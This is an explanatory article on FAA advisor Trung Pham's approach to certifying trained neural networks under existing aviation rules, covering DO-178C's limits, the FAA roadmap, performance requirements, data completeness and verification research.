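# Trung T. Pham on certifying machine learning under existing aviation safety methods

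## Pham's role, and why a trained network does not fit DO-178C

Trung T. Pham is the chief scientific and technical advisor for artificial intelligence and machine learning at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates civil aviation safety in the United States. He joined the agency in June 2022 with a background in control engineering as much as in computing. According to the FAA's *Trung T. Pham, Ph.D* (2022), he worked on automation and robotics for the space station programme at NASA's Johnson Space Center, taught control theory and neural networks at the University of Houston, and was a professor at the US Air Force Academy. He still held the advisor post in February 2026, when the FAA last updated his staff page, *Trung Pham, Ph.D*.

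Machine learning builds a program by fitting it to example data. In a neural network, the kind of program most at issue in aviation, training adjusts many numbers, called weights, until the outputs match the examples closely enough. Aircraft and avionics companies want networks for processing images and for calculations that are too slow to run in flight by ordinary methods. Pham has publicly taken the position that the FAA could approve a network by keeping the existing rules, treating the network as an engineering component, stating what it must achieve, and examining its data. But a trained network does not fit DO-178C, the industry standard for developing airborne software, because the standard assumes that a person wrote the logic and can explain it.

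### How the roadmap came about

The FAA's outside advisers, the Research, Engineering and Development Advisory Committee (REDAC), pressed the agency for a position on machine learning. REDAC's aircraft safety subcommittee met in March 2022 under Terry McVenes, who also heads RTCA, the standards body that publishes DO-178C. McVenes (2022) reported in *Subcommittee Report* that the FAA had no roadmap for issuing guidance on machine learning. The subcommittee wanted a roadmap to tell industry the order in which guidance would appear for systems of differing criticality, for different sources of training and test data, and for updates to a model already in a certified system. After its August meeting, it repeated the request and asked the FAA to act quickly (FAA, *Subcommittee Report*, 2022). In its finding, the subcommittee dismissed other regulators' roadmaps as "vague, ambiguous, and not useful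 to the industry". It did not name the regulators, but the FAA's European counterpart, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), had published a roadmap in February 2020.

Pham told Adams in *I'm Here to Learn* that he had a "six-month honeymoon period" in the job before the committee asked what had happened to its roadmap. He presented a work plan on 28 February 2023. The FAA's *Subcommittee on Aircraft Safety (SAS) 2023 Spring Meeting Minutes* (2023) give October 2023 as the planned rollout date. Pham's *FAA Roadmap on Artificial Intelligence Safety* (2024) says that writing began in May 2023, discussions with industry followed in October 2023 and March 2024, between three internal reviews, and the official release came in August 2024, ten months later than planned. The Air Current, a trade publication, reported a quieter release at an experts' meeting on 24 July, the day after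 David Boulter, the FAA's associate administrator for aviation safety, signed the document. Pham led the work, but the text is the agency's, so his slides and interviews are better evidence of his own views.

The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* lists seven principles:

- work within the aviation ecosystem, using existing requirements and methods unless they prove inadequate
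- focus on safety assurance and safety enhancements
- avoid personification, treating AI as a tool and keeping people responsible for it
- differentiate between learned AI, which is trained beforehand and stays fixed in service, and learning AI, which keeps changing in service
- take an incremental approach
- gain experience in lower-risk applications first
- use industry consensus standards where appropriate.

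The roadmap only partly meets the advisers' request. It sets an order, from low criticality to high, but gives few dates for the guidance itself. The FAA planned draft policy papers for late 2024 and position papers on particular uses for early 2026, but it gave no date for the advisory circulars that would set out general guidance.

### How the FAA approves aircraft software

The FAA's top-level regulations for aircraft systems and equipment are performance-based, meaning that they specify a result but not a method. The applicant must show that a system performs its intended function and does not introduce an unacceptable hazard. This requirement is the same for mechanical, electronic and software systems.

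The next step is a safety assessment. Engineers list the aircraft's functions, consider what would happen if each one failed or misbehaved, and assign it a design assurance level (DAL). The levels run from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, through B (hazardous), C (major) and D (minor), to E, where a failure has no safety effect. The level also depends on the aircraft. In the roadmap, the FAA suggests that level D may suit a system whose failure could cause loss of control if the aircraft is a small drone.

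The DAL then sets how rigorously the developer must work, and DO-178C gives the details for software. The FAA and EASA both accept the standard as a means of compliance, which is a way to show that a design meets a rule, rather than as the rule itself. DO-178C is built around a chain from requirements to code and tests. For a low-fuel warning, for example, a system requirement calls for an alert when less than thirty minutes of fuel remain. Engineers refine this into software requirements, such as how to combine the quantity reading with the burn rate and how to treat a failed sensor. A programmer writes code for each of these, and testers write tests from the requirements, with values on either side of the threshold. Traceability consists of the documented links along the chain in both directions, which show that every requirement has code behind it and that every piece of code serves a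 requirement.

Structural coverage measures how much of the code the requirements-based tests exercise. If a block of code never runs, either the tests are incomplete, a requirement is missing, or the code does something nobody asked for. The coverage DO-178C requires depends on the software level. At level C, the tests must execute every statement. At level B, they must also take every decision both ways. At level A, they must also show that each condition within a decision can independently change the decision's outcome. Level D has no coverage objective.

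Much of DO-178C concerns the way developers work, partly for a statistical reason. Software does not wear out. It fails when some combination of inputs exposes a mistake that was present from the start, and no test campaign can try every combination. FAA guidance for large transport aeroplanes puts the tolerable probability of a catastrophic failure at around one in a billion per flight hour. Observing such a rate directly would mean running the software for something like a billion hours, or about 114,000 years. Regulators therefore accept less direct evidence. They look at the product, through reviews and tests, and also at the discipline of the process behind it, because they reason that a stricter process leaves fewer mistakes. This is a judgement from engineering experience, and nobody can convert "level A" into a measured failure rate. But because regulators rely on process evidence,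 a developer who loses part of it cannot simply make up the loss with more testing, at least at the higher levels.

### Where a trained network breaks the chain

Suppose a company trains a network to find the runway in a camera image. The company can still carry out the first steps in the chain by writing a system requirement (report the runway's position to within so many metres, in stated weather and light), assigning it to the component that will contain the network, and obtaining a DAL from the safety assessment.

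In conventional engineering, the developer would next write lower-level requirements and explain how each serves the one above. With a trained network, the FAA says, "those links are broken". The lower-level requirements are the trained model itself, which may be thousands of weights doing basic arithmetic. No engineer chose −0.37 as the value of a particular weight, and nobody can say which requirement that value serves or what would go wrong if it were −0.36. Nor can the developer work upward from the weights to explain why together they meet the runway requirement and do nothing else.

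Coding the network is then almost trivial, which is part of the problem. Pham (2023), in *Roadmap to AI/ML in Aviation at the FAA*, fitted the core of such a program onto one slide: three nested loops, a dozen lines counting the brackets. Each neuron (one unit of the network) multiplies its inputs *x* by weights *w*, adds up the products and passes the sum through a fixed function *f*:

*y* = *f*(*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ)

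The loops repeat this for every neuron in every layer. The same dozen lines of code can run a network with ten weights or ten million. Pham calls the software a "container" because what the network does depends on the numbers inside.

DO-178C works well for checking the code that implements a network. For example, the innermost line of code on Pham's slide reads its inputs from the wrong cells, because it steps through layers instead of the neurons of the previous layer. The mistake hardly matters in an illustration, and it is the kind that a DO-178C review, or a test against the specified algorithm, is meant to catch. But the standard "can only verify that the codes represent the computational algorithm", Pham wrote. By his account, it cannot verify that the network's configuration fits the training data or that the parameters satisfy the functional requirements, and it cannot enforce protection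 of the code and parameter values. The gap over functional requirements is the most serious, because a company could implement a badly trained network flawlessly and pass every check on the code.

Structural coverage is meant to expose behaviour that nobody asked for, but it cannot do this for a trained network. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer explain in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that every input exercises all the neurons to some degree, so a single test case can achieve 100% coverage. The three engineers work for Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, which have an interest in seeing networks approved, yet they concede the point without qualification. Ordinary code keeps its different behaviours in different branches, so a branch that no test reaches is a warning. A network applies the same multiplications to every image, whether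 it shows a runway at noon or a motorway in fog. Even if all its weights were replaced with random numbers, the same test would still execute every line.

Trained networks also complicate failure analysis, in which engineers normally work through the ways a component can fail and trace the effects of each on the aircraft. The FAA warns that a trained model's anomalous behaviour may be impossible to identify beforehand. It suggests extensive stress testing of the component, with further tests at system and aircraft level to analyse failures. That may well be enough for a low-criticality function. Level A would require on the order of a billion hours of testing, because testing would have to provide assurance that used to come partly from process evidence.

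Requirements still lead from the aircraft down to the component. Once a trained model exists, developers can trace its definition into code or hardware by nearly conventional means, and the FAA calls this stage "entirely traditional". But there is no accepted link between the component's requirement and the trained model. Few dispute this. Bezzecchi and colleagues cite a 2020 industry research report and a 2021 joint statement by the standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE, both of which found traditional development assurance insufficient on its own, and they report that the FAA and EASA endorsed those concerns. *Towards certifiable AI in aviation* (2024) also finds that the current guidelines for systems, software and aeronautical data do not entirely cover AI.

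### Existing regulation and inadequate guidance

Given all this, advice to keep existing regulation can sound odd, and Pham's recorded statements on it seem at first to conflict. In November 2023 he spoke at a machine learning workshop that RTCA hosted for nearly 200 people. RTCA (2023) reported that he stressed "the need for modifications to existing regulations" because of the unusual challenges of AI. His September 2024 slides include the line "Use as Much Existing Regulation as Possible". RTCA's *Webinar Taps FAA Chief Scientist for Perspective on Assuring Safety of AI/ML* (2024) attributes much the same view to him in August 2024, and reports that he spoke favourably of the safety record that DO-178C had supported.

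The earlier slides suggest that Pham did not change his mind between 2023 and 2024. His February 2023 work plan, in *Roadmap to AI/ML at the FAA*, already aimed to use "as much existing scheme work as possible", and his April slides have "framework" in place of "scheme work". The November remark is the exception, but it is the weakest evidence because it is a one-sentence paraphrase by the host and names no regulation. The workshop was about whether RTCA's standards needed changing for machine learning, so "regulations" may well have meant the whole body of rules, guidance and standards, though the report does not make this clear.

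The FAA's web page *Technical Discipline* introduces Pham's field and dates from the same week as Boulter's signature. It says without qualification that assuring the safety of "such systems" cannot rely on "traditional aviation design assurance". The preceding sentence concerns applications that continuously improve a system's performance during its operating life. Read strictly, the warning therefore covers learning AI. The roadmap is just as cautious about learning AI, which the FAA treats as a research topic that may need new regulations. However, the page is loosely written, and a reader could fairly take the warning to cover machine learning in general.

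Even on that broader reading the conflict mostly goes away, because the roadmap separates rules from guidance, though the word "regulation" tends to cover both. The FAA expects the performance-based rules to be "adequate for the safety of learned AI implementations" but calls the existing guidance for software and complex hardware "not adequate". DO-178C belongs with the guidance. An agency can therefore keep the rule that a system must perform its intended function safely, while holding that the usual way of proving it does not work for a network. Pham's slogan is about the rule, while his April 2023 slides are about the proof. The November remark also fits if it was about guidance.

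The slogan leaves out an exception in the roadmap's first principle for requirements and methods found inadequate, and the FAA has already found software methods inadequate. "Expected to be adequate" is also a forecast. Elsewhere in the roadmap, the FAA leaves open whether AI will need modified regulations, new ones, or special conditions, which are extra requirements for a design with novel features. So if the November report is read literally and Pham is asking for changes to the rules themselves, his position would go somewhat further than the FAA's text but would not flatly contradict it.

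The more serious reservation is that adequate rules give an applicant little help. A rule that a system must do its job without unacceptable hazard is adequate for almost any technology because it specifies so little about how to show compliance. The FAA itself acknowledges that industry "lacks a method for the safety assurance of AI", and the advisory subcommittee had complained that companies were reluctant to put machine learning into new products while certification remained uncertain. Keeping the rules avoids a long rulemaking, but it does not settle what evidence the FAA will accept in place of the missing links, and that uncertainty was holding the companies back.

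So far the agency has answered project by project, through issue papers, which record how it will settle a novel question in a single certification project. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe an approved issue paper for a small Collins Aerospace network that suggests cruising altitudes to pilots, who can ignore the suggestions. This supports Pham's position, because the FAA and the company agreed on a means of compliance under existing rules. But the function is level D, and DO-178C has no structural coverage objective at that level.

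## Judging the trained model by its performance

Pham proposes to get past the missing link by judging how well the finished network performs, instead of explaining why each weight has its value. He starts by treating AI as an engineering component. According to the roadmap, a trained model is a mathematical function, and writing that function into software is ordinary engineering. Pham would then have the regulator check whether the function meets a stated minimum performance.

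### A component that cannot bear responsibility

Pham calls AI "an engineering component, not an intelligent being" in *Taxonomy of Machine Learning, and its Role in Developing AI Systems* (2025), his slides for an International Civil Aviation Organization workshop. He had called it an "engineering tool" in his September 2024 slides. "Component" suits his argument better, because a component has a specification and a place in a larger system.

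Pham's contrast between a trained model and a being is mainly about responsibility. In his interview with Adams, he gives the example of satellite navigation in a car. A voice tells the driver to turn left, but the driver decides whether to turn, and after an accident the car's operator and owner pay for the damage. Pham does not want people to treat the GPS as a co-pilot that shares the blame. He expects aircraft to have realistic voices, and perhaps a holographic figure in the next seat, but says the pilot would still be responsible for operating the aircraft.

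The FAA's roadmap also argues that, for safety, pilots need to understand how their automation works and how it fails. A pilot who thinks of a system as a colleague may expect it to fail as a person would, or may try to reason with it. The FAA therefore accepts that AI can perform autopilot functions but not that it can be a copilot.

The GPS example fits advice better than automation, since a driver can look at the road and ignore the voice. The FAA says that when automation takes over a task from people, responsibility moves from the human operator to the system's designer. RTCA reports that Pham similarly said in August 2024 that developers would always be responsible for their products. Pham and the FAA agree that a person or company must answer for the system, but who that is depends on what the system does.

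In his May 2025 slides, Pham assigns responsibilities for supervised learning, in which a network learns from examples paired with the right answers:

- developers of the training software are responsible for learning assurance, which is confidence that they have found and corrected errors in the learning process
- developers of the model are responsible for its functionality and behaviour
- implementers are responsible for the final software that goes into the aircraft
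- applicants for certification are responsible for the safety of the aircraft with the AI system in it.

The model's developers have to explain why a runway network mistakes a wet road for a runway, while the implementers have to explain why a network that works on the developers' computer gives different answers in the aircraft. The applicant is responsible for the aircraft in both cases, so it needs evidence from everyone else. Pham does not mention the training data when he describes the four groups, although he calls data "the major factor driving the development work" in the same slides. Presumably the model's developers would be responsible for the data too.

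### The model as a mathematical function

The FAA divides the search for a means of compliance for learned AI into two steps. The first is to view the system as a model, "which is just a mathematical function". For a runway network, the function takes the brightness of each pixel and outputs a position. The second step is to implement the function.

Pham's presentation of this reflects his background in control engineering. His April 2023 slides show an artificial neuron beside a PID controller, a standard device for holding something such as an aircraft's altitude at a set value. The controller multiplies a signal, its accumulated past and its rate of change by three fixed numbers, called gains, and adds up the results. A neuron likewise multiplies its inputs by weights and adds up the results. Pham also replaced the machine learning term "uncertainty in learning" with "error", the difference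 between the network's actual output and the output in the training data.

The comparison is fair as arithmetic, but an engineer can explain what each of the three gains does, and nobody can do that for a million weights. For this step, though, Pham only needs the network to be a definite function that engineers can test, and a learned AI system is one. Ganesh Pai, an engineer at NASA's Ames Research Center, makes the point in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025). A model that has stopped learning always gives the same output for the same input, so it is either always right or always wrong on that input. It still has a probability of failure, because the inputs vary:

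P(failure) = Σ 1(*x*) P(*x*)

The sum runs over every possible input *x*. P(*x*) is the probability of meeting that input in service, and 1(*x*) equals 1 if the network gets it wrong and 0 otherwise. The resulting failure probability depends on the surroundings as much as on the network. A network that fails only in fog has a higher failure probability in San Francisco than in Phoenix, even with the same weights. A performance figure therefore means little until the developer states the operational design domain, the range of conditions in which the system is meant to work.

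The requirements for an item come from the system level, whatever method the developer uses to build it. Pham concludes that verifying that the item meets them "should also be independent of the developer's choice of how to develop it". On this view, a runway detector must pass the same test whether a programmer wrote its logic or a training algorithm set its weights.

Aviation has not judged software by its performance in this way, though the approach is attractive. Pai notes that hardware items have numerical safety targets, whereas the software guidelines were deliberately written without failure probabilities. Pham's argument would therefore require measured performance to carry more weight in certifying a network than it does in certifying ordinary code.

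The FAA is more cautious than Pham's conclusion might suggest. Its roadmap proposes an industry standard for "black-box" validation, which judges an algorithm by its inputs and outputs alone, but only for "some learned AI where black-box strategy is adequate". It also lists as a research question whether a designer can define performance requirements good enough to assure the safety of the whole system.

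### Setting the minimum

Pham explained minimum performance to Adams using the example of software that recognises airports, which could stop a pilot from landing at the wrong airport in the right city. Houston has two large airports, Hobby and George Bush. Pham asked why the FAA should care if the software recognises one more reliably than the other, so long as its minimum performance is good enough for safety. He contrasted this with face recognition in policing, where uneven accuracy is an ethical problem. The FAA's authority covers only safety, and he doubted that it could require equal recognition rates. He called the question "an ongoing debate".

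Whether software passes can depend on whether the minimum applies to all the test images together or to each airport separately. Suppose the requirement is 99% correct recognition, and the test uses 9,000 images of George Bush airport and 1,000 of Hobby airport. Software that is right on 99.8% of the George Bush images and 92% of the Hobby images scores 99.02% overall and passes, yet it is wrong about one time in twelve at Hobby. If the 99% applies to each airport separately, the software fails, and the FAA could reject it on safety grounds without any authority over equal treatment.

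The roadmap contains a harder case, a pilot-health monitor that works better for some ethnicities than for others. The FAA considers the wider social effects of AI outside its authority, but it treats this case as a matter of safety. The designer must show that the monitor works "across the entire community of pilots without unfair advantages". Setting a minimum for each group would ensure that the monitor works for everyone, but "without unfair advantages" seems to require more. Suppose the minimum is 98%, and the monitor detects 99.9% of medical emergencies in one group and 99% in another. It would pass under Pham's reasoning about airports, but might not under the wording of the roadmap. The case is fairly close to practice, since Pham's examples of supervised learning in aviation include monitoring a pilot's face for fatigue.

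Pai finds that current guidance does not explain how to get from a safety target to a performance requirement for a model. Pai works through an example, adapted from earlier research, in which a camera on a taxiing aircraft looks for No Entry signs and warns the crew. Losing the warning is a minor failure, because the pilots are also looking for the signs, so the target is no more than one failure in 1,000 flight hours. The safety assessment allots part of this to signs that the network misses, at 4 in 10,000 flights. An aircraft encounters two signs on an average flight, so the limit per sign is 2 in 10,000. The network gets twelve images of each sign, and the system confirms the sign if the network detects it in enough of them.

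How accurate the network must be on a single image to meet the safety target depends on how far its errors coincide. If one detection in twelve images were enough and the errors were independent, the network could miss the sign in 49% of images. If the system needed six detections, which would reduce false alarms, the network could miss it in about 12%. But twelve pictures of one sign, taken within seconds of each other, share the same glare and nearly the same angle. If the network fails on all of them together, the extra images do not help, and it can miss the sign in only 0.02% of images.

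### Six engineering characteristics

A recognition rate is only one property of a model. At technical meetings with industry, the FAA described six characteristics that determine whether a trained model can reliably meet its operational requirements. Bezzecchi and colleagues define them as follows:

- Precision is how closely the model's output agrees with the expected output in the data used to build it.
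- Behaviour is what the model does. Intended behaviour is its output for inputs inside the operational design domain, and unintended behaviour is its output for inputs outside it.
- Expected error is a statistical measure of the error when the model makes predictions.
- Level of confidence is a quantitative, statistical assessment of how good the model's output is.
- Sensitivity is how much the output changes when the input changes.
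- Data completeness is whether the data used to build the model cover all valid inputs.

The FAA expects applicants to write requirements for each system based on these characteristics and to provide evidence that the deployed system meets them.

Separating precision from expected error is useful because a network that had memorised its training images would have perfect precision and could still do badly on new ones. Sensitivity covers another weakness, such as a runway estimate that jumps by fifty metres when a few pixels change. The definition of level of confidence needs work because the term could mean the statistical support for a claimed error rate or a score that the network attaches to each output, and these require different evidence. The definition of behaviour also needs work because it oddly counts a wrong answer to a valid input as intended behaviour. Applicants would have to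 control such mistakes through their requirements on precision and error.

The six items and their definitions come from the industry engineers' account of what the FAA told them. Pham does not set out the list in the text of his May 2025 slides, but the approach is recognisably his. In those slides he discusses data completeness and mentions that model developers are responsible for behaviour. The "error" in his April 2023 slides is close to what the list calls precision. He also told Adams that the FAA was analysing data to obtain a system's "basic engineering characteristic".

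### The Collins Aerospace case

The best evidence that the FAA will work this way is Collins Aerospace's Recommended Cruise Level function, the level D network that suggests altitudes to pilots. Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins, describe how the company and the agency dealt with it. Collins first submitted a white paper, which covered:

- the network's design, its intended use and its operational design domain
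- the training data, how Collins collected and prepared them, and the training procedure, including the tools and settings
- test results showing that the trained model met its requirements for accuracy and reliability.

The FAA and Collins then agreed on how this evidence could satisfy the airworthiness rules and recorded the agreement in an issue paper. It applies to several technical standard orders, the FAA's minimum performance standards for particular kinds of equipment. This supports Pham's view that minimum performance is already familiar in aviation.

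Collins chose an easy function on purpose. Kyle Ford, a technical fellow at the company, told a business aviation panel that it "wasn't a new capability" and that the goal was to test the certification path. *Certifying the Future* (Evans, 2025) reports that Collins worked with the FAA for more than a year. Ford also sided with Pham, saying that Collins verifies a feature by its behaviour and its effect on safety, however it is implemented.

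Bezzecchi and colleagues conclude from the case that developers can certify novel machine learning algorithms under existing processes. This conclusion is too strong, because an issue paper settles how a company will show compliance and does not itself approve a product.

The function also avoids the hardest problems. The network replaces a conventional algorithm that needs too much computation, so Collins could presumably run the old algorithm offline to find the right answer for any test input. No such algorithm exists for finding a runway in a photograph, so people must label the images, and they can label only a limited number.

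The low assurance level matters even more. At level D, DO-178C does not require developers to write low-level requirements or trace them upward, so it does not require the link that a trained network breaks. Level C does. *Runway Sign Classifier* (2023) goes through the level C objectives for a network that reads runway signs. It counts the trained model as the low-level requirements, which meets the objective that such requirements exist. But it finds that tracing makes it "practically infeasible" to identify derived requirements (those that developers add during design) directly, and that no relevant metric exists for analysing the network's test coverage. A company moving up one level from the Collins function would therefore face several objectives that the Collins agreement did not have to address.

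### How much testing a performance claim needs

Researchers in software reliability have a standard objection to relying on tests alone. Suppose a network completes *n* independent trials, in conditions representative of service, without a failure. If its true probability of failure in each trial is *p*, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which that chance falls to 5%:

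(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small *p* the logarithm of 1 − *p* is close to −*p*. If each flight hour counts as a trial, a company would need about three billion hours without a failure to show a rate below one failure in a billion hours. Ten thousand aircraft flying day and night would take 34 years to complete them. If one failure occurred, the company would need about 4.7 billion hours in total.

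The same arithmetic applies to hand-written code, but it matters more for a trained network, which lacks some of the process evidence that regulators accept instead of such testing.

Simulation helps when engineers can generate the inputs, as they can for a function like the Collins one. A computer can run a small network billions of times in a few days. Images are harder because the trials must be independent and representative. A camera taking 30 frames a second produces 108,000 frames in an hour, but they may show only a few approaches. Designers can also rely less on the network. In Pai's example, the failure is only minor because the pilots are watching for the signs themselves.

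In its roadmap, the FAA proposes starting with functions whose failure matters little, and with experimental aircraft and small drones, then moving to more critical uses as experience grows. Its argument is based on the value of experience, but the statistics also support this order. For a minor failure, with a target of one in 1,000 flight hours, the same formula gives about 3,000 hours without a failure. Ten aircraft flying ten hours a day would complete these in a month, so a company can test a network's performance against its safety target at this level.

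However, those hours do not count towards a more critical function. A clean record for an altitude adviser is not evidence that a runway detector is safe. Even for the same function, retraining produces a new model, and the FAA requires safety assurance for each new version. In 2024 the FAA thought that internationally agreed methods for high-criticality learned AI "might be possible in three to five years" with focused research, and it listed the step from advisory to safety-critical systems among the subjects that still needed study. Early projects cannot supply the three billion hours, but the FAA can learn from them what evidence to ask for.

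## Data quality, and behaviour the data do not cover

Pham uses "explainability" to mean a description of what a component does more than a reason for each output. An engineer who installs a fuel pump needs to know how much fuel it delivers at each pressure and temperature, but does not need a theory of the metal. Pham wants a similar description of a neural network. He told Adams that people blame a lack of explainability when they cannot give even "a functional description of that component". He said the FAA's first step is to look for this information in the data. The system integrator, the company that fits the component into a larger system and then into an aircraft, can then use that information.

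The idea is sensible because engineers can read the data but not the weights. They can count how many training images show a wet runway or a low sun, and training sets every weight by fitting those images. But two companies that train on the same images from different random starting weights may end up with networks that agree on those images and disagree on others. The data therefore record what the developers wanted the network to do, but only partly determine what it does. In *Approach and Guiding Principles for Developing AI/ML Components and their Standards*, presented at an FAA meeting in March 2024, the NASA researcher Neogi (2024) listed as an open question whether anyone can extract an "actionable specification" from a dataset. Pham's plan requires this to be at least partly possible.

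He also concedes a gap. The data must be complete, he told Adams, "but nobody knows how to assure that completeness requirement".

### What Pham asks of the data

Pham's May 2025 slides have a section called "Data in the Context of Machine Learning", which makes four points. The first is that data should be complete across the operational design domain, because the model's reliability depends on it. Pham illustrates this with two drawings of a domain, one with complete data and one with incomplete data.

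He then warns that redundant data can shift a model's estimates. Suppose a network estimates distance from a blurred image, and in service half of such images come from 1,000 metres away and half from 2,000. A network trained to minimise its average squared error will estimate 1,500 metres. If the developers happen to collect nine times as many images from the nearer distance, it will estimate 1,100. Developers sometimes over-sample on purpose to give a rare but dangerous condition enough weight, and this also helps with completeness, which requires examples of rare conditions. But a test set used to estimate a failure rate has to reflect how often each condition occurs, so a developer may well need one dataset to cover rare conditions and another to estimate the failure rate.

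Pham also wants data on a uniform scale. If one input is altitude in feet and another is an angle in radians, the altitudes run into the thousands while the angles stay below about six, and altitude can dominate the training just because of its units. Pham writes that a common scale "will eliminate bias", which is too strong, because rescaling doesn't correct bias from over-sampling or missing conditions.

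Finally, Pham says developers must protect the integrity of the data for future audit. Someone investigating why a network misread a runway needs the exact images the developers used. This is the most practical of the four requests, because ordinary record-keeping can meet it. The slides also state completeness as an aim, but give no method for achieving it.

### Ten points in a hundred cells

An invented example shows why completeness is hard to check. A runway detector depends on two conditions, the distance to the runway and the height of the sun, and its developers divide each into ten bands. They collect ten images, one in each distance band, with the sun in the lowest band in the nearest image and one band higher in each image after that. A separate report on each condition would show all ten bands covered. But the images cover only ten of the 100 combinations of distance and sun height,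 and none shows a nearby runway under a high sun.

Each further condition multiplies the number of combinations by ten:

| Conditions, with ten bands each | Combinations | Share that ten diagonal points cover |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 10% |
| 3 | 1,000 | 1% |
| 6 | 1,000,000 | 0.001% |
| 10 | 10,000,000,000 | 0.0000001% |

A developer recording one new combination every second would need 12 days to fill the grid for six conditions and 317 years for ten.

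*From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, German Aerospace Center, 2026) reports much the same pattern in real data for VerticalCAS, an experimental system that advises pilots to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. Five variables describe an encounter: the difference in altitude, the vertical speed of each aircraft, the time to closest approach and the previous advice. The researchers divided these into bands, which gave 55,296,000 combinations, then reduced the total to 192,000 by treating the other aircraft's vertical speed and the previous advice as a single band each. Their 1.97 million rows of data, from earlier simulations, filled 6,455 of the combinations, or 3.4%, with an average of about 300 rows in each. The simulations were not designed for coverage, so the low figure is no criticism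 of them, but it shows that a large dataset can still leave most combinations empty.

Some combinations in the grid can be excluded on physical grounds. An aircraft climbing or descending at 3,200 feet a minute can close about 530 feet in ten seconds, so one that is 1,000 feet above or below with ten seconds left cannot become a threat. Stefani and colleagues excluded such cases, along with encounters in which the aircraft are already moving apart vertically. This cut the grid to 76,416 combinations, of which the data filled 2.6%.

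They argue that the cuts discard no combination that matters for safety. This is doubtful for aircraft that are moving apart. If a pilot is below another aircraft and descending, a faulty network could advise a climb and create a conflict, and tests without such encounters would miss the fault. Treating the previous advice as a single band has a similar weakness, because the system uses that advice to keep its instructions consistent from one second to the next.

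Stefani and colleagues count a grid cell as covered if it contains one data point, so even a full grid would show only that someone had tested every region. They acknowledge that this does not show that the model behaves correctly there. Neogi explains why a few tests give less assurance for a network than for a physical component. Physical behaviour is mostly continuous, so if a beam holds at ten tonnes and at twenty, engineers can trust it at fifteen. A network's output can change sharply between two nearby inputs.

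For images, developers cannot build the grid from the network's inputs, because even a small greyscale picture of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 of them. Cofer (2023), in *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, asks whether developers could instead measure completeness in "scenario space", using conditions such as weather and viewing angle. This makes the grid manageable, but someone has to choose the conditions, and the grid will omit any that nobody thinks of. EASA expects test data to cover the whole domain, but Stefani and colleagues find that it has not settled how an applicant should demonstrate this.

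### Behaviour nobody asked for

The FAA calls a network's output unintended behaviour only when the input lies outside the operational design domain. If a runway detector's domain is daylight, for example, any runway position it reports at night is unintended. More daytime images will not correct such output, so the designers must either keep the crew from using it at night or add something that recognises unsuitable images.

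Cofer, of Collins Aerospace, uses the term more broadly to include bad responses to inputs that are inside the domain but between training examples, large changes in output after small disturbances, and failures near the domain's edge. His usage suits safety work better because it covers wrong outputs for valid inputs.

The FAA is working with NASA on a set of criteria that deals with such behaviour directly, the Overarching Properties. They grew out of a workshop that the FAA held in 2015. Holloway (2022), in *The Overarching Properties & Overarching Properties Related Arguments Part 1*, defines them in terms close to these:

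- Intent means that the written record of what the system should do is correct and complete, compared with what its stakeholders need. Those needs include the demands of regulations and of the safety assessment.
- Correctness means that the implementation does what the record specifies, under all foreseeable operating conditions.
- Innocuity means that any part of the implementation that the record does not require has no unacceptable impact, which is one that compromises the safety assessment.

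Holloway introduces the idea with an imaginary oracle that is never wrong. If the oracle confirmed that a system had all three properties, a regulator could approve it without knowing how the developers built it. This is close to Pham's view that verification should not depend on the developer's method. Without an oracle, applicants must use evidence to argue that the system has each property, and Holloway still makes some demands on process. For example, developers must define how they will work and then work that way. But they must show correctness from one tier of requirements to the next only "when tiers of decomposition are used". A developer who goes straight from the component's requirement to the trained model might therefore avoid the missing link in traceability, but would need much stronger evidence of correctness.

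Pham adopted the properties early. In his April 2023 slides, he put them at the centre of certification and gave university researchers the task of finding efficient ways to compute whether a network has intent and correctness. For innocuity, he looked instead to research on monitoring systems in flight.

The FAA calls innocuity the largest challenge for AI and wants research into "aberrant or unexpected behavior", but says little about why it ranks innocuity first. The definition suggests that innocuity is harder to show because it concerns behaviour nobody wrote down, so engineers cannot check it against a written description as they can intent and correctness. In ordinary code, they can find the unintended part, such as a leftover debugging routine, and remove it or show that it is harmless. A network has no such part, because it uses the same weights for every image.

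FAA-sponsored research has since applied the properties to a much harder case. After an earlier study at level D, Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, constructed safety arguments for a hypothetical system that uses three cameras to keep an aircraft on the runway's centre line after touchdown. They assumed level A to test the arguments severely. They found the approach promising but in need of more work before it is robust and practical. The study helps to show what an applicant would have to argue, but it does not show that the evidence could be produced for an actual network. The report does not represent FAA policy.

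### Proving what a network will do

Mathematical analysis can fill some of the gaps between data points. For example, engineers might prove that a detector's error changes by at most 0.1 metres for each metre of distance from the runway. If they test it every 100 metres along the approach, every position is within 50 metres of a test, so the error there can exceed the error at the nearest test by at most five metres. This works for one condition at a time, and covering several together still requires a grid of test points.

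To prove such a limit, software calculates with whole ranges of inputs instead of single values, so one calculation covers infinitely many inputs. If a neuron computes 2*a* − *b*, and *a* and *b* each lie between 0 and 1, its result must lie between −1 and 2. However, the ranges become too wide as they pass through more layers. If two neurons both pass on the value of *a*, and a third subtracts one from the other, the result is always 0, but a program that tracks only the ranges will give a range of −1 to 1. More exact methods also track how the values are related, but they take much longer.

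Cofer reports that he and two colleagues found a real fault in a Boeing collision avoidance network through formal analysis with a program called Marabou. They stated properties that the network should have, and Marabou searched for inputs that violated them. When both aircraft flew in the same direction less than 2,750 metres apart, the network always turned its own aircraft away, as the engineers expected. But it did not turn away when the other aircraft was approaching at the minimum distance. A test campaign could have missed this fault if it included none of the inputs that cause it.

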